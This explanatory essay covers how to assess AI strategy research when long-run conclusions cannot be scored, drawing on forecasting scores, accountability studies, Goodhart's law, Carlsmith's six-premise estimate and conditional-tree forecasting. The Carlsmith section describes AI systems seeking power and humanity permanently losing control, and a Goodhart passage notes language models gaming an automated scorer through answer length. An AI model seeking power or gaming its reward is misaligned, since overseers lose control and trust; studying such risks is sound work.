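# Judging the quality of AI strategy research without outcome feedback

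## What AI strategy research is and why its conclusions go unscored

AI strategy research is the study of which goals, policies and priorities would make the arrival of advanced AI go better. Strategy researchers study what governments, companies and funders should do about AI systems, while technical researchers build those systems or test them for dangerous behaviour. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, which he later marked as no longer endorsed, Carrick Flynn described the field as the study of how people can best get through the arrival of advanced AI, including its politics, economics, military uses, governance and ethics. Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* defines strategy research more narrowly, as the work of choosing high-level goals. Clarke separates this from tactics research, which looks for plans that would reach those goals, and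 policy development, which turns the plans into requests that an official could act on. A single document often does all three, so the broader definition is more practical.

People act on this work. In Clarke's example, if AI with very large effects on society is close, slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising, and if it is far off, the whole subject probably deserves less priority. A funder who believes the wrong answer will spend years on the wrong programme. Yet funders have little to check the answers against. Luke Muehlhauser based his career advice in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* on the premise that the field lacks strategic clarity and consensus. Waiting to see who turned out to be right, the usual way to learn whom to trust, mostly fails here.

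### What kinds of claim the research makes

Joseph Carlsmith's report estimates the probability that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. *AI 2027* is a timeline scenario describing how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superhuman systems within a few years. A policy paper might recommend that governments build the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Each of these works mixes several kinds of claim, only some of which could ever be checked.

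The recommendation of a halt probably rests on four kinds of claim: that dangerous systems are coming (a descriptive forecast), that states would keep to a halt if they signed one (a conditional forecast), that a halt would lower the risk (a causal claim), and that the lower risk is worth the delayed benefits (a value judgement).

| Kind of claim | Invented example | When it could resolve |
|---|---|---|
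| Descriptive forecast | AI systems will do most of the research at some AI company by the end of 2028 | On the date named, if the wording is precise; for a claim about 2070, decades from now |
| Conditional forecast | If the US and China sign a halt by 2030, one of them will break it within five years | By 2035 if they sign; never if they do not |
| Causal claim | A halt would lower the probability of catastrophe | Never directly; indirect evidence may come from similar measures in many places |
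| Value judgement | Removing one percentage point of risk is worth ten years of delay | Never by observation |

Conditional forecasts are easy to confuse with causal claims. Suppose that half of all possible futures are cooperative, with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and half are hostile, with a 20 per cent risk. Suppose also that states sign a halt treaty only in the cooperative futures, and that the treaty itself has no effect. A forecaster can correctly say that the risk is 5 per cent if states sign and 20 per cent if they do not. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that signing cuts the risk by 15 percentage points, because states sign only when relations are already good. Even a perfect record on conditional forecasts would therefore not show whether signing reduces the risk, which is what matters most to a policymaker.

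### How a forecast earns a score

When a claim does resolve, scoring it is simple. One standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70 per cent to each of a hundred events, about seventy should occur. The probabilities have to be on record because, as Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has done well if she claimed 50 per cent confidence and badly if she claimed 90. It is also easy to look well calibrated without any forecasting skill, for example by giving 50 per cent to heads on each toss of a fair coin.

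The Brier score is harder to game. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could raise their marks by what *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) calls "hedging" or "playing the system". For a yes-or-no event, the version in common use today is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score, so the same forecast would get 0.08 or 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 2.

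Squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes that the probability is *p* and announces *f*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what she announces, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. If her true belief is 0.8, her expected score is 0.16 if she announces 0.8, 0.20 if she announces 1, and 0.25 if she announces 0.5. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by announcing their true beliefs.

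Brier's example also shows why calibration is not enough. Rain fell on three of ten occasions, and the actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Someone who had said "30 per cent" all ten times would have had perfect calibration but a worse score of 0.42, because the actual forecaster could tell the wet occasions from the dry ones.

### Why the outcomes do not come back

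The same arithmetic works outside weather forecasting, but it needs a record of outcomes, which strategy research lacks for four separate reasons.

The plainest reason is the long horizon. Muehlhauser studied how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead tend to be, on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). A proper experiment would have taken at least ten years, so he turned to old forecasts, but found it difficult to learn much from them. Some were precise enough to judge, such as a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast of "wide access" to a central data storage facility between 1971 and 1991, where "wide" could mean thousands of people or billions. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Even precisely worded forecasts could be hard to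 check. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, the available sources had figures for other years but not for 2000. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever went back to check them. A long horizon therefore makes scoring harder as well as slower, because definitions change, statistics stop being collected, and the people who cared about the forecasts move on.

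A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the second cannot be observed, however long researchers wait. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. He sees how those people perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so he cannot tell from experience whether the test works over its full range. The manager could hire a few low scorers as an experiment, but a government that adopts a licensing law for AI cannot rerun the same decade without the law.

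A third difficulty is that there is only one history. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer a thought experiment: imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, and nobody can say how. The history that did occur is a single draw from a wide range, and a single draw says little about a probability. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, and 2070 arrives without one. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, both excellent. An observer who had thought the two equally credible should now favour the lower estimate by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It would take about thirty-one independent questions of this sort, all ending quietly, to push those odds to 20 to 1. (If the catastrophe does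 happen, there may be nobody left to keep score.)

Finally, when people heed a warning, their precautions remove the direct evidence that it was right. Suppose an analyst puts the risk of some disaster in the next decade at 30 per cent, and governments take precautions that cut it to 3 per cent. A sceptic says that the risk was 3 per cent all along and the precautions were a waste. Both now see a 97 per cent chance that the decade will pass without the disaster, so if it does, that result favours neither of them, although the public will probably side with the sceptic. The analyst can protect herself a little by wording the forecast as "30 per cent if nobody acts", which is more honest, but that forecast no longer applies once somebody acts. The remaining evidence is indirect, and comes from near misses, places that ignored the advice, and signs that the predicted mechanism was at work before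 anyone intervened.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Missing feedback affects the researchers as well as the people who assess them, because judgement improves through correction. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced a pair of terms for this. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment kind when people get accurate and timely feedback, and wicked when feedback is "lacking or misleading", in which case they can learn to have confidence in answers that are quite inaccurate. (The "wicked problems" of planning theory are a separate idea, which, as Chan and Xiang (2022) recount in *Fifty years after the wicked-problems conception*, comes from a 1973 article by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber.)

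Hogarth's examples, two of which David Didau quotes on his education blog, include a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether it rained, and an emergency-room physician, who sees how a patient responds in the short term but does not always get adequate feedback. Another is an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was known for spotting typhoid before the symptoms showed. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted the disease and was always right, because his hands were carrying the infection from patient to patient. A heeded warning distorts feedback in the opposite direction, because people who act on the forecast can prevent the predicted harm and so make the forecast look wrong.

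Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer later made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where she applies what she learned. The environment is kind if the two match, even with a lot of random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically, for example because some data is missing, the population has changed, or the person's own actions have altered the results. Hogarth and his colleagues also class any prediction beyond the range of past data as wicked, and they warn that larger samples might not fix a systematic mismatch. Much of AI strategy involves such predictions, because researchers learn from present systems and institutions and apply the lessons to systems more capable than any on record. Even the feedback they do get may therefore come from the wrong range.

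### Where strategists could have earned their intuitions

Daniel Kahneman, who long documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who long studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions work, set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had prolonged practice in it, with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and Klein's colleagues found that some could detect infections before blood tests did. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any public cue. An environment can be regular enough even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker, for example, is full of chance, but good bets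 reliably pay off over many hands. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity environment", where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. That is probably stronger than their evidence allows. They rely on Philip Tetlock's study of expert political forecasts, but Muehlhauser notes that only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published in 2005. He also notes that accuracy fell less between short and longer horizons than he had assumed. Whether or not the first condition holds, the second condition, practice, fails because nobody has practised on dozens of transitions to advanced AI.

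Writing out a strategic argument allows other kinds of check, but somebody still has to decide how probable each premise is, which historical analogy fits and which considerations to leave out, and those decisions usually rest on intuition. Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective confidence is an unreliable sign of sound judgement, partly because it tends to depend on how coherent the information is rather than how good it is. A coherent scenario can therefore produce more confidence than its evidence supports.

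Strategy work varies, though. BlueDot Impact's *AI strategy careers* orders its approaches from empirical to conceptual, starting with monitoring (of the semiconductor supply chain, for example) and moving through historical analogy towards philosophical work. The most empirical work can meet both conditions. Someone who tracks chip production or the growth of training runs deals with fairly stable trends and can find out within months whether last quarter's expectation was right, if she wrote it down. Forecasts of what a legislature will do next year fall in between, with prompt answers but fewer repetitions and weaker cues. Estimates of what a treaty would achieve, or of the total risk this century, meet neither condition.

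Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for professionals being skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and they think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors can be skilled with accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman sees it as a source of overconfidence in finance professionals and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on short-term questions but whose feedback on long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A strategist with a good record on chip exports may sound just as sure about 2070, and neither she nor her readers can easily tell which questions her skill covers.

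## Four meanings of quality, and how to test an indicator of it

The "quality" of a strategy report can mean at least four things. It can mean that the conclusion is true. It can mean that the reasoning is sound, so that the conclusion, at the stated level of confidence, follows from the evidence the author could have had at the time. It can mean that the report is useful, in that someone who reads it makes a better decision. Or it can mean that the report is influential, in that people act differently because of it, for better or worse.

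Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, draws similar distinctions for weather forecasts. A forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster thinks, quality if it matches the weather, and value if it benefits users. His "quality" is close to truth and his "value" to usefulness, but consistency is closer to honesty than to soundness. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, note that forecasters fully control their consistency but others find it difficult to verify. Sound reasoning is easier to inspect, provided the author writes it down.

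### Where the four meanings come apart

Suppose an analyst hears a rumour at a party and, because of it, predicts that a government will pass an AI licensing law within the year. The law passes. Her conclusion was true, and anyone who prepared for the law was better off, but her reasoning was poor. If a funder pays her to do it again, the next prediction will also rest on rumour.

Conversely, a sound argument can prove wrong. Even a well-calibrated analyst will be wrong on about a fifth of her 80 per cent forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) observe in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that governments ask intelligence analysts to predict events that may be inherently unpredictable, then blame them for both missed threats and false alarms.

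A false model can also be useful. A researcher might model competition in AI as a race between two identical companies, each of which can see exactly how far ahead the other is. Nobody believes these assumptions, but when she varies them, she finds that the result depends mostly on whether the leader knows it is leading, which no one has studied. The model's conclusion may be worthless as a prediction, but it still helps a funder decide what research to commission next.

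Finally, quality can mean influence. A report can be correct, well argued and exactly what a minister needs, yet have no influence because nobody reads it. Influence is probably best treated as a multiplier, since a widely read report with a bad recommendation does more harm than an obscure one with the same recommendation.

Even truth and usefulness can differ more than one would expect. Murphy notes that a forecast's value does not rise linearly with its quality, and that better forecasts may not always bring more benefit if people ignore that quality has many aspects. Brooks and Doswell compare a forecaster who is wrong by 1°F ten times with one who is exactly right nine times and wrong by 10°F once. Both have the same average error, but most users would probably be better off with the first. Similarly, a more accurate estimate of AI risk has no practical value if every plausible figure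 leads to the same decision.

For most long-run conclusions in AI strategy, soundness is the only one of the four that anyone can assess directly when the work appears. It is therefore a sensible default meaning of quality, although funders care about soundness because sound work should be true, and so useful, more often than careless work.

### Judging people by process or by outcome

It matters how much more often a careful analyst is right than a careless one. Suppose the careful analyst is right on 80 per cent of a certain kind of question and the careless one on 60 per cent. If a funder compares them on one question each, they will do equally well 56 per cent of the time. When their results differ, the careless analyst will come out ahead about 27 per cent of the time. Results on a few questions are therefore weak evidence about method, and this seems to be a reason to judge the method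 itself.

Psychologists have studied this choice as a form of accountability, the expectation of having to answer to somebody for one's judgements. Under process accountability people answer for how they reached a decision, and under outcome accountability they answer for how it turned out. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large literature on all kinds of accountability and asks when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

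Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), people who had to explain their process were less likely to keep investing in a failing course just because they had already invested in it. They also gave better-calibrated probabilities and searched more thoroughly for information. A common explanation is that outcome accountability puts people under stress without giving them guidance on how to do better.

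Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability did not know what their evaluators would count as a good process, so they had to think in a way that would satisfy almost anyone. Employees usually do know, and can follow the approved procedure even if it is a bad one. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. They typically told people in the process group that someone would interview them about their thinking, which signals respect, while some people in the outcome groups only received a bonus for good results.

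The first of these worries applies strongly to strategy research, where a few funders have well-known views. In an experiment with advertising agency staff, *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answer to over the most accurate information. A strategist who knows that her funder expects advanced AI soon could present a process that looks impeccable and reaches the same view. But judging by results also creates temptations. In an investment simulation by Pitesa and Thau, described in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, people who had to justify expected outcomes made more risky choices that benefited themselves at their client's expense, and people who had to explain their process made fewer.

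The kind of task also seems to matter. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found in three studies that process accountability consistently improved judgement on simple tasks, where each piece of information can be weighed separately. The advantage did not extend to complex "configural" tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Much of strategy looks configural. For example, whether a company's lead over its rivals makes the world safer depends on how the company would use the lead and whether the rivals know about it.

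*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no clear overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability was ahead by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 ahead to 0.03 behind. It did better by 0.48 standard deviations on the six more complex tasks, while process accountability did better by 0.96 on the three simpler ones. This split is tentative, because results varied widely within each group and only three experiments used simpler tasks.

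One of the nine, a forecasting tournament with 422 participants, is closer to strategy work than the others. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and their lead grew during the season. The group accountable for reasoning wrote explanations that persuaded more readers to change their forecasts, but each change improved accuracy by about the same amount as a change prompted by the other group. However, these forecasters had more than a hundred questions in ten months and learned the answers. Accountability for accuracy probably helped because forecasters could learn from outcomes, which a strategist writing about 2070 can't do. It seems reasonable for assessors to use real outcomes wherever they exist and, where they don't, to avoid reducing good process to a checklist.

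### Four tests for an indicator

An indicator is anything observable now that someone uses as a sign of quality, such as a reviewer's score, a forecasting record or the author's reputation. Four tests seem most useful for deciding how much weight to give an indicator.

- **Correlation with quality.** Do better reports actually score higher? The assessor has to say which of the four meanings is at stake, because a count of government citations could be an excellent measure of influence and a poor one of soundness. Agreement between reviewers is not enough either, since they may share the same mistake.
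- **Resistance to gaming.** Would the indicator still work once researchers know about it and want to score well?
- **Speed.** Does the score arrive before the decision it should inform? A verdict in 2035 cannot help with a grant renewal in 2027.
- **Cost.** How much money and expert time does each assessment take, including the time of the people under assessment?

A high score on a badly chosen measure can be meaningless. Murphy recounts that in 1884 Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experimental programme of tornado forecasts. The forecasts were more than 95 per cent correct on a measure that critics soon showed to be deficient. Tornadoes are rare, and if one occurs on 2 per cent of occasions, a forecaster who always says "no tornado" will be right 98 per cent of the time.

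An indicator that does well on one test can do badly on another. Thorough review by several experts may track quality well but take months. Checking the author's previous employers takes a minute, but a mediocre researcher who has worked for a good employer passes that check easily.

### The arithmetic of selection

To see how much quality a funder loses by using an indicator that is only weakly correlated with quality, suppose it receives many proposals and funds the 10 per cent that score highest on the indicator. If the indicator and true quality are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, a proposal that scores *x* on the indicator has an expected quality of *rx*.

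The top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing proposals by the indicator rather than at random therefore raises their expected quality by about 1.75 × *r* standard deviations. The gain is 0.53 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.3, and 1.05 with a correlation of 0.6. About 29 per cent of the funded proposals would still be of below-average quality with the weaker indicator, compared with about 10 per cent with the stronger one.

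Combining indicators helps, but how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If two indicators each correlate *r* with quality and *s* with each other, their average correlates with quality at

*r* × √(2 / (1 + *s*)).

If two indicators each correlate 0.3 with quality and have independent errors, they still correlate 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) with each other, because both partly reflect quality. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.41 between the combined indicator and quality. If the two indicators correlate 0.6 with each other, that falls to about 0.34.

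| How the funder chooses the top 10% | Correlation with quality | Average gain, in standard deviations | Percentile of a proposal with that average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 50th |
| One weak indicator | 0.30 | 0.53 | 70th |
| Two weak indicators that correlate 0.6 with each other | 0.34 | 0.59 | 72nd |
| Two weak indicators with independent errors | 0.41 | 0.71 | 76th |
| One stronger indicator | 0.60 | 1.05 | 85th |
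| Perfect knowledge of quality | 1.00 | 1.75 | 96th |

The difference grows with the number of indicators. Ten indicators that each correlate 0.3 with quality, and whose errors are independent, would together correlate about 0.71 with it. If the ten correlated 0.6 with each other, they would reach only about 0.38, and adding more could never raise that above 0.39. A funder who asks ten people from the same circle for their opinion may therefore learn little more than from asking two of them, and would probably do better to find someone who would make different mistakes.

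The same arithmetic can compare indicators that cost different amounts. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money to fund ten. She could check all 100 with a cheap indicator that correlates with quality at 0.3, for a gain of about 0.53 standard deviations. For careful reviews that correlate at 0.6, she could afford only twenty. If she picked those twenty proposals at random and funded the better half, the gain would be about 0.48. Using the cheap indicator to pick the twenty would be better than either, with a gain of about 0.87 if the errors are independent.

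All of these correlations are illustrative. **The true correlations for AI strategy research are unknown**, because measuring them would require comparing the indicators with a trusted score of quality, and no such score exists for long-run conclusions. A funder can use the formulas to calculate what a given correlation would be worth, but not to find out which indicators have it.

### Goodhart's law

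The calculations also assume that the indicator keeps its relation to quality when people start to use it to make choices. According to Goodhart's law, it often doesn't. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975 as a remark about statistical regularities that collapse when someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

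Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, occurs even when nobody behaves badly, and it already appears in the table above. An indicator reflects both quality and noise, so the highest-scoring proposals tend to have been lucky as well as good. When the correlation between indicator and quality is 0.3, the top-scoring tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the indicator but only 0.53 on quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

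Its severity depends on the noise. With normal distributions the damage is mild. Within the chosen tenth, the correlation between indicator and quality drops from 0.3 to about 0.13, so the indicator is nearly useless for ranking the funded proposals against one another. But stricter selection would still raise the average gain, to 0.80 for the top 1 per cent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) therefore treats a fall in correlation as only a first check, and recommends looking at what happens to the goal itself.

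El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the very highest scores may be mostly error when the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, as they define it, further selection on the measure becomes useless, and in the strong form it becomes harmful. Their rough rule is that, at a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Public attention probably has a heavy tail, because a few reports spread very widely for reasons that have little to do with their arguments. A funder could use such an indicator only to screen out the lowest-scoring reports, and choose among the rest by some other means.

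In extremal Goodhart, very high scores come from conditions where the usual relation between the indicator and quality no longer holds. Reports with forty sources may be better than reports with five, but a report with nine hundred was probably padded. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the indicator without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which concerns language models trained against an automated scorer, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length alone produces longer answers that are no better. Likewise, a funder who requires fifty pages will get longer reports, but not necessarily better ones.

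Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Similarly, a strategist who hears that funders reward good forecasting scores might fill her record with easy questions. Suppose that such efforts double the variance of the scores and that the extra variation is unrelated to quality. A correlation of 0.3 between scores and quality would fall to 0.21, and the funder's gain would fall from 0.53 to 0.37. An indicator may therefore perform better in a test on old reports, whose authors had no reason to game it, than it will once grants depend on it.

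## Breaking long-run conclusions into claims that can be forecast

Nobody can yet score an estimate of AI risk for 2070, but a reader can ask which assumptions it depends on and whether any of them can be tested sooner. Some researchers split a conclusion into premises and give each a probability, so that critics can identify the premise they doubt. Others look for earlier events that would change the conclusion, so that at least some evidence arrives within a few years.

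### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined the worry that people will build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, and that humanity will permanently lose control to them. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith split the worry into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had come true.

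| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Running product with ten points added to each of the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52.0% | 67.5% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 33.8% |
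| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25.3% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.7% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 12.0% |

He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Multiplying the six figures gives a probability of about 5 per cent that all six premises are true.

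Multiplying the figures gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on the earlier premises. The 40 per cent for loss of power, for example, applies to a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who pictures today's world instead will probably choose a much lower figure, and her product will be lower than the probability she believes.

Small changes also compound. Few readers would object strongly to 75 per cent instead of 65 for any one premise, but adding ten points to each of the first five raises the overall probability to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent. Carlsmith's own tests with low and high figures gave overall probabilities from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

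The breakdown is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling the total. A critic who accepts every figure except the 40 per cent for the difficulty of building safe systems, and raises that to 90, gets a total of 11.6 per cent. A critic who instead changes only the 65 per cent for whether capable systems will be possible, raising it to 95, gets 7.5 per cent. On these figures, a funder who wants to pin down the risk has more to gain from research on whether safe systems are hard to build than from research on when capable systems will arrive.

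In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His note gives only the new total, so a reader can't tell from it which premises he had changed his mind about.

### Whether long chains understate the risk

Some readers thought 5 per cent far too low. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's forum post about the report, objected that the estimate amounts to about 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Others suspect a problem with the method. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who called this problem the "multiple stage fallacy".

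Forecasts that multiply the chances of several steps can be too low, partly because people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that the world is either hard or easy, with equal odds, and that a disaster needs three steps. Each step has a 90 per cent chance in a hard world and a 10 per cent chance in an easy one. Each step has a 50 per cent chance when considered separately, so a careless forecaster multiplies the three chances and gets 12.5 per cent. The right answer is 36.5 per cent, because the world is probably a hard one if the first step has happened. The chance of the second step is then 82 per cent, and if that happens too, the chance of the third is 89 per cent.

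People may also be reluctant to give anything a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent will give a ten-step argument at most 35 per cent, even if every step is almost certain. A conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this, calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

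*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises the more basic objection that the breakdown lists what a catastrophe needs instead of what safety needs. This choice can change the estimate a lot, because multiplying several probabilities can make whichever outcome is broken into steps look unlikely. Suppose humanity must get six separate things right to reach lasting safety, and has an 80 per cent chance with each, given success with the earlier ones. The chance of getting all six right is only 26 per cent, which leaves a 74 per cent risk.

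Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can mislead too, because readers of a short argument may miss how many things have to happen. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that he does not see giving up decomposition as a solution. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. He also restated it by giving a probability for each way things could turn out fine, and again got about 95 per cent for safety.

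These checks are weak, as he partly concedes, because he was already used to the six premises and tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions. The positive version also keeps the structure criticized in the review, since humanity is safe if any one premise is false. A better check would be to give different versions to separate groups of people who had seen none of them.

The criticism that a long chain can push an estimate down seems right, but it doesn't show by how much, and other biases push the estimate up. Carlsmith notes, for example, that detailed visions of the future like his tend to be wrong, and that the people he discusses AI with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. It is probably best to build the estimate in several ways and treat the gap between the results as part of the uncertainty.

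### Conditional trees

Splitting an argument into premises is not enough to make it forecastable. Carlsmith doubts that his premises are precise enough for a prediction market, and most of them might not resolve for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore looked for earlier and more precise questions. One of these, developed from an expert's suggestion, resolves positively if by 2030 Carlsmith is at least 90 per cent confident that a system meeting his definition of a capable planning system exists.

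That question comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). A conditional tree starts with a person's probability for a distant outcome, then branches on whether an earlier event happens and shows what the probability would be in each case. Further events can add more branches. The outcome in this study was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which the researchers defined as the world population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

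The team interviewed 24 people, of whom 21 were experts on AI and existential risk. The other three were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for an event in the next few years that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would raise that probability a lot (or lower it, if it was already very high). The interviewee gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened, and usually did the same for two later dates. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

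Staff then turned the suggestions into 75 questions, which involved compromises. One expert described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of administrative life and the authorities respond badly. The final version counts any one of five events, such as AI systems in some country freezing the assets of 1 per cent of the population for a year, or preventing 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. The thresholds make the question easier to resolve, but the final version omits the authorities' bad response, which was part of the expert's worry.

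### How much an answer is worth

A forecaster needs some way to compare such questions. On average, she learns little from asking about a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen, or about a likely event that would barely change her mind. McCaslin and colleagues combine an event's probability and its effect on her beliefs in a measure called the value of information, which is how much she expects the answer to one question to change her belief about another.

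Let *p* be her current estimate of the risk and *c* the chance of the event. Let *a* be her estimate of the risk if the event happens and *b* her estimate if it does not. The value of information is then

VOI = *c* × *D*(*a*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*b*, *p*),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

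The best possible question would settle the matter, so its value is the entropy of the current estimate *p*, which is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). The study reports each question's score as a percentage of this maximum.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5 per cent. She thinks that a certain event has a 20 per cent chance, and that the risk is 13 per cent if it happens and 3 per cent if it doesn't. Her figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5. The value of information is

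0.2 × 0.04768 + 0.8 × 0.00488 = 0.0134,

and the maximum is 0.1985, so the question gets 6.8 per cent of the maximum.

Another measure of the answer's value is the expected improvement in her Brier score, which is 0.2 × 0.08² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0016. The largest possible improvement is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the same question scores only 3.4 per cent of the maximum. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the institute's measure uses logarithms, which give more weight to large proportional changes in small probabilities. Readers comparing scores from different studies need to know which measure each study uses.

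High scores are hard to reach on either measure, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If an event would raise her estimate from 5 to 50 per cent, she can give the event at most a 10 per cent chance, since otherwise her current estimate should already be above 5 per cent.

The measure also depends entirely on her own beliefs. If she is wrong about how AI could cause a catastrophe, she may give a high value to an event that has little to do with it. A high score shows that the event is a crux for her, meaning that learning whether it happens would substantially change her view of the main question, but it doesn't show that her view should change.

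### What the 2024 study found

Rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. The team used their answers, along with rankings by five people who stood in for worried experts, to choose eleven questions for a longer survey. It later added two that the quick screening had rejected. The superforecasters were supposed to spend about twenty minutes on each question there. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

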